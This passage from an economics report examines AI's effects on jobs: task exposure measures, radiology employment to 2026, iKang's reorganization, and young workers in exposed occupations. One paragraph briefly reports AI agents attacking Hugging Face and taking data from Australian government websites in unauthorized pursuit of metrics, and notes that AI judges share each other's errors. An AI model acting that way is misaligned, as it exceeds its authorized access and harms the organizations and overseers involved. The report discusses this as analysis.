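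Each worker who stays in this job is still busy all day and produces 60 percent more. The firm would therefore need 0.25/0.4, or 62.5 percent, of its workers if customers wanted no more output than before, and all of them if customers wanted 60 percent more. The job would count as half exposed on an exposure measure, which scores how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Reading that score as a forecast that half the labor will go overstates the loss, because it ignores what people do with the time they get back.

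The worker is in a good position here because the machine can do only one of the tasks. If it could do both at quality 0.4, the firm could produce 0.16 without a worker, and the worker would add only 0.24, slightly less than before the machine arrived. With a machine of quality 0.9, the worker would add 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. Better machines can therefore raise pay for years and then lower it once they can also do the task that had been the bottleneck.

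Firms also may not automate in the order this example suggests. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model work as a sequence of steps and let AI carry out several in a row. They find that giving each step to whoever is relatively better at it can then be the wrong choice. If AI already does the steps on either side, a firm may do better to have AI do the middle step too, even when a person is relatively better at it.

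### From exposure to a forecast

In July 2026, Gans turned these ideas into advice for people who use exposure measures. The occasion was a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would spend their time on the other 10 percent. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replied that this could happen, but that a firm might also just employ fewer people. To tell which is likelier, a forecaster should ask:

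1. Are the exposed tasks minor ones, expert ones or bottlenecks on which the rest of the job depends?
2. Does the remaining work take more expertise than the old job, or less?
3. Can workers use the time they save to do the remaining tasks better?
4. Will employers merge what is left into broader jobs or split it among specialists?
5. How much more will customers buy if the service gets cheaper or better?
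6. What do the available data miss, such as longer hours or more intense work?

David Autor and Neil Thompson raised the question about expertise, and showed that pay and employment can move in opposite directions. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it and those who can may earn more. If software does the hardest part instead, more people qualify, and pay may fall while employment rises.

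The question about redrawing jobs matters because workers in another job can bear the loss. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans finds that a senior job can survive automation while the junior job that included the automated task disappears. For example, automating document review could eliminate a paralegal's job but not the lawyer's, and a study of lawyers alone would then find no harm.

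This answer is more useful than "ambiguous", but it is still not a forecast. An analyst can use a job description to identify exposed tasks, but not to predict how much more customers will buy or how an employer will reorganize the office. Most of the evidence on those two questions arrives after firms have adopted the technology.

### Does AI still supply only prediction?

In the original argument, judgment stayed with people because machine learning produced only predictions. AI agents make that division harder to maintain. Given a goal, an agent chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next, often through a long task with nobody approving each step. Other systems specialize in assessment. TypeSafe AI's model Jev, which prompted Hill's *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), classifies, scores and ranks cases for other software to act on. Its users can set a confidence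 level above which the software acts without human approval.

Gans defended the old view in October 2026, in an exchange with Acemoglu on X. Acemoglu had asked whose objectives AI systems serve. Gans (2026) answered in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that with machine learning "there is always a human choosing the objective function." Developers decide which errors are worse when they train a model, and the people who rate its answers add their own judgment.

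This defends the definition fairly well, since an agent that picks an action still draws, however indirectly, on preferences that people put there, but it is a weak defense of jobs. In the original models, somebody had to exercise judgment again and again as new situations came up, whereas a few people can choose an objective once for millions of decisions. Suppose a bank has 200 loan officers who weigh the risks of each application, and it replaces them with a system whose objective a committee of five has chosen. Humans still supply all the judgment, but 195 jobs have gone, and the five committee members may not even work for the bank.

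The better argument for jobs is that people specify objectives badly. The same exchange discussed agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and taken data from Australian government websites. Acemoglu suspected that the agents were pursuing metrics nobody could fully specify, and so met them in unauthorized ways. Gans agreed that the behavior was distorted, but thought people could learn to manage it. Managing it would require somebody to check what agents do. Other machines can do some of the checking, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Hill cites a study in which nine leading AI models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

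In *Execution and Evaluation*, Li Gan (2026) scored 19,265 tasks from the O*NET database by whether the person produces something or judges whether it is right. In Gan's model, jobs with more judging lose less labor to AI. But the model assumes that people will keep some of the judging because they must certify results and answer for them. Those reasons are largely legal and institutional, and they could change even if the technology did not. US white-collar occupations heavy in production have grown more slowly than others since 2012, with no break after 2022, so the pattern is not good evidence about the effects of recent AI.

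Gan also raises a longer-term problem. People may learn to judge work by first doing it themselves, so firms that automate junior tasks could later run short of senior staff who can check work competently. It is too early to test this.

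## Radiologists and other test cases: what happened to employment by 2026

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most, and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling. He later distinguished between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and the advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on things outside Hinton's expertise. In 2025 Hinton said he had only been talking about image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

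The ten years are now up, which makes radiology the longest-running test of the 2019 article's argument.

### Two tasks out of 29

Agrawal and colleagues answered Hinton by examining the tasks that radiologists do. The O*NET database lists 29, and they judged that image-recognition AI would directly affect two: performing or interpreting imaging procedures, and interpreting images with computer-aided detection. The other 27 include taking patients' histories, injecting contrast agents, doing biopsies, teaching residents and explaining results to the doctor who ordered the scan.

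Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concluded that the number of radiologists could rise or fall, depending on how many more scans doctors ordered and whether radiologists kept their other tasks. They were not sure radiologists would keep them. A primary care doctor or even a social worker might be better placed to judge what a patient should do next, and an experienced technologist, who operates the scanner, might be better at supervising other technologists.

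Two tasks out of 29 is 7 percent, but counting tasks gives reading scans the same weight as planning for a power failure, so time is a better measure. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The count of two is also out of date, because AI now helps with writing. Rad AI sells software that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and is meant to save close to an hour a shift.

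### How many more scans would it take?

If AI eliminated the 36 percent of their time that radiologists spend interpreting images and left the rest of their work on each case unchanged, each case would need 64 percent as much labor as before. By this report's calculation, hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before only if the number of cases rose by 56 percent (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56).

Whether cases rise that much depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If the price of a case fell in proportion to the labor it requires, to 64 percent of its old level, an elasticity of 1 would keep employment steady, because total spending would stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, cases would rise by 25 percent and employment would fall by 20 percent, while an elasticity of 1.5 would raise employment by 25 percent.

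The price would probably fall by less than that, since a scan also needs a machine, a technologist and a building. If radiologists' labor made up a quarter of the cost, the price would fall by only 9 percent, and the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 4.7 to save every job, a level few services reach.

But waiting also burdens patients and doctors, and faster results have increased demand for scans before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, the median time to report an X-ray for a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Mousa reports that imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and that no radiologists were laid off. Doctors also found new uses for scans. For example, they began using whole-body CT for ordinary trauma cases, having previously reserved it for exceptional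 ones. The scanners themselves improved over the same years, so faster reading does not explain all of the growth.

The 36 percent may also be too low for the radiologists most at risk. A reader of Works in Progress, the magazine that first published Mousa's essay, pointed out that the study's working day included meals and personal time, and that much of the rest was teaching and interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide procedures such as biopsies. Many radiologists do neither. Half did no interventional work in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). By the same calculation, someone who reads scans from home for 80 percent of the day would need five times as many cases.

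### The American record

American radiologists have done well so far. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10 percent in ten years. That growth was steady but modest, since the US population grew by roughly 6 percent over the same period. Recruiters had 7,469 radiology jobs open in May 2026, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days.

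Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, according to a Medscape study. Mousa puts the 2025 average at $520,000, which is 48 percent above the 2015 average, though general inflation accounts for most of that increase. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an average of $353,960 for the 31,960 radiologists it counted in May 2023. Its survey omits the self-employed, so it misses many partners who own their practices. It probably also includes trainees, since the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $80,000.

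Hospitals are also training more radiologists. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026), there were 1,129 first- and second-year places in diagnostic radiology in 2022, 1,208 in 2025 and 1,239 in 2026. Places in integrated interventional programs grew much faster, from 168 in 2022 to 238 in 2026. Hospitals filled all but one of the diagnostic places in 2022 and 98 percent in 2026, so there is little sign yet that Hinton's warning has put students off.

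More scans also mean more work for the people who take them. In November 2026, the opinion piece *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) put the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging technologists at 600. Agrawal and colleagues expected this kind of indirect effect at earlier stages of production, although a shortage can also come from too few people entering the occupation.

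### Why AI had not replaced them

Part of the explanation is that the tools were narrow. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most looked for one finding in one type of image. About 60 percent of the models covered stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which accounted for only a minority of scans. A model's accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals that had not supplied its training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labeled surgical staples as bleeding. A 2024 investigation estimated that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all.

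Doctors' decisions did not always improve when they used a machine's predictions. An earlier kind of software, developed in the 1990s to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, did well in trials. But in a study of 43 community clinics, the seven that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists using such software caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it caught 68 percent. Many of those using the software seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The hopeful cases in the 2019 article depend on people combining the machine's estimate with their own knowledge, which these doctors often could not do.

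Rules and insurance also limited the use of AI. The FDA holds software that reads scans without a doctor to a much higher standard than software that assists one. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, partly because one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

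Radiologists' other tasks and the growing demand for scans make up the rest of the explanation. Radiology case loads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Faster, cheaper imaging, an aging population and wider insurance coverage all contributed.

Agrawal and colleagues argued in 2019 that employment might hold up even after AI took over reading images, because radiologists also do other tasks and demand could grow. If radiologists kept their jobs mainly because the tools were weak and the law required a doctor, most American hospitals have not yet tested that argument.

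### Are radiologists a good guide to other jobs?

One commenter on Mousa's essay thought the rules mattered far more than demand, and that workers without that protection, such as software developers, should expect a different result. Mousa was more hopeful, and concluded that software should at first lead to more human work in the many skilled jobs where tasks are varied, stakes are high and demand is elastic.

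Gans drew reassurance from radiology too. People had called radiologists the canary in the coal mine, and he pointed out that a live canary is better evidence than a dead one, because it means the air is safe, whereas a dead one may have died of something other than gas. Radiologists were plainly at risk but were thriving, which he said "should give us more confidence" about other jobs, though he added that the signal was not perfect.

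Radiologists' continued employment is reassuring about other jobs only if those jobs share similar conditions, and no law requires a licensed human to sign off on a translation or a piece of code. Gans's partial answer is that insurers fear large-scale errors, which are a real risk even without regulation. A bank or an airline that let software make all its decisions would face the same risk. But radiology offers little reassurance about work where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

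### A Chinese company that needed fewer radiologists

The screening company iKang provides a closer test of the argument. It has more than 150 branches in China, which mostly provide annual medical checkups that employers buy for their staff. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, describe how iKang reorganized the reading of scans. Two or three radiologists at each branch used to read its scans. iKang began piloting AI in 2021 and extended it to every branch in 2025. The AI now reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist, usually in one of 16 regional centers, then looks at the whole scan and makes the final judgment.

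The number of radiologists fell from about 400 to 160, while iKang continued to read about 8 million images a year. The average radiologist went from reading roughly 20,000 images a year to 50,000. By iKang's estimate, the AI cut reading time by about half, which would explain a fall from 400 to about 200 if radiologists did nothing but read images. The rest of the reduction presumably came from the reorganization. Regional centers can balance the workload when one branch has too few images to read and another has too many, and iKang also began paying bonuses for extra readings. But the AI made the centers possible, so its effect can't be cleanly separated from that of the reorganization.

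The iKang case fits the break-even calculation well. An employer buys one checkup per employee per year, and a faster reading gives it little reason to buy a second. Because there was almost no extra demand, the time saved led to job losses. The radiologists who stayed were generally the more experienced ones with good records, and they received higher pay, so human judgment became more valuable even though the company employed fewer radiologists.

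Much of this account relies on iKang's own reports, including that it missed fewer diagnoses and that complaints, already few, fell by about half. One company's headcount also does not show what happened to the roughly 240 radiologists who left, some of whom may have found work in hospitals. Gong and colleagues contrast iKang with the Mayo Clinic in the United States, which increased its radiology staff by 55 percent in a decade. A large hospital has many more uses for a radiologist than a checkup center does.

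### New York's public hospitals

At iKang a person still looks at every scan. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, the largest such system in the United States, wants to go further. At a forum on March 25, 2026, he said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," if hospitals were ready to challenge the regulators. Under his proposal, as described in Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, AI would read scans such as mammograms first, and radiologists would check only those it flagged as abnormal. New York State would have to change its rules to allow this.

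Another hospital executive on the panel, David Lubarsky, said that the AI at his hospitals was "actually better than human beings." For women not at high risk, he said, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because few women who go for screening have cancer. If 50 in every 10,000 do, a machine that declared everybody healthy would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. Lubarsky's figure also leaves out false alarms, which determine how much work would remain for radiologists. If radiologists read only the mammograms the AI flagged, they would have 90 percent fewer to read if it flagged 10 percent, but only 50 percent fewer if it flagged half.

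Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, who practices in San Diego, said that readings by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reported from a radiology conference in April that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful. Both sides have a financial interest, since hospitals want to spend less on radiologists and radiologists want to keep their work. Still, the proposal shows that some large employers see the rules as the main thing keeping them from employing fewer radiologists. If New York changed the rules, that would be a much better test than the past ten years have been.

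### London's cabbies and the transcriptionists

Agrawal and colleagues were more willing to predict harm to workers in other occupations. Their rule was that workers are at risk when their core skill is prediction, which implies that transcriptionists and London taxi drivers should have suffered. Neither forecast is easy to check against official job counts.

The forecast for the cabbies was mainly about income, which taxi license counts do not measure. The counts also exclude Uber's drivers, whom London licenses separately, so they cannot show whether more people now drive for a living. Even a steep fall in taxi licenses could have several causes. The pandemic kept passengers at home, London began requiring new cabs to be able to run without emissions, which made them more expensive, and Uber competed on fares and convenient booking as well as on navigation. To isolate the effect of automated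 route prediction, a researcher would need cabbies' earnings from before and after the apps arrived, and a comparison group facing the same pandemic and the same fares.

Many radiology departments already used AI to turn dictated reports into text in 2019, and Agrawal and colleagues wrote that the direct effect was to eliminate transcription jobs. A fall in the official count of transcriptionists would fit that forecast, but it could also reflect hospitals sending dictation to cheaper countries and doctors entering their own notes in electronic records. The official count also leaves out freelancers because it covers only employees.

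The same limits apply to other occupations whose work the article treats as prediction. Neither paralegals nor translators had disappeared by May 2025, when US employers employed 392,880 paralegals and legal assistants and 52,060 interpreters and translators (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). But these totals don't show how many people would have had such jobs without the software, and they exclude self-employed translators, such as those who lost work on the freelance platform after ChatGPT's release.

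### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses broader and more recent data from ADP, which handles payroll for many American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The paper divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

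They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

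The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, and base pay did not adjust the way employment did. Most of the people affected were never hired, so a survey of people who had lost their jobs to AI would miss them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. The most important caveat is education. Young workers' employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrank to about 9 points once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. Young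 graduates may have been struggling for other reasons, or AI may be hurting them by replacing what people learn in college. The gap persists when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, both of which favor an AI explanation.

The exposure scores do not separate prediction from judgment, so the study cannot directly test whether AI replaces prediction but not judgment. Its closest test compares occupations by how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tended to hand Claude whole tasks. Where people worked with it more collaboratively, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This supports the article's distinction between substitutes and complements, but people can hand over tasks that require considerable judgment or collaborate on tasks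 that require none.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the age gap may arise because AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, and complements what they learn through practice. Practice improves both judgment and prediction, as it does for a radiologist who has seen thousands of tumors, so the age gap doesn't necessarily mean that juniors do the predicting and seniors do the judging. The gap may also arise simply because employers find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss somebody.

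The core-skill rule, as Agrawal and colleagues applied it, does not explain the gap either, because it assigns one core skill to a whole occupation and the young and old workers here have the same occupations. The rule could explain the gap only if juniors spent more of their day on prediction than seniors in the same job. At iKang they apparently did not, since all the radiologists in a branch followed the same procedure on different scans before the AI arrived. The company mostly kept the ones who were better at it.
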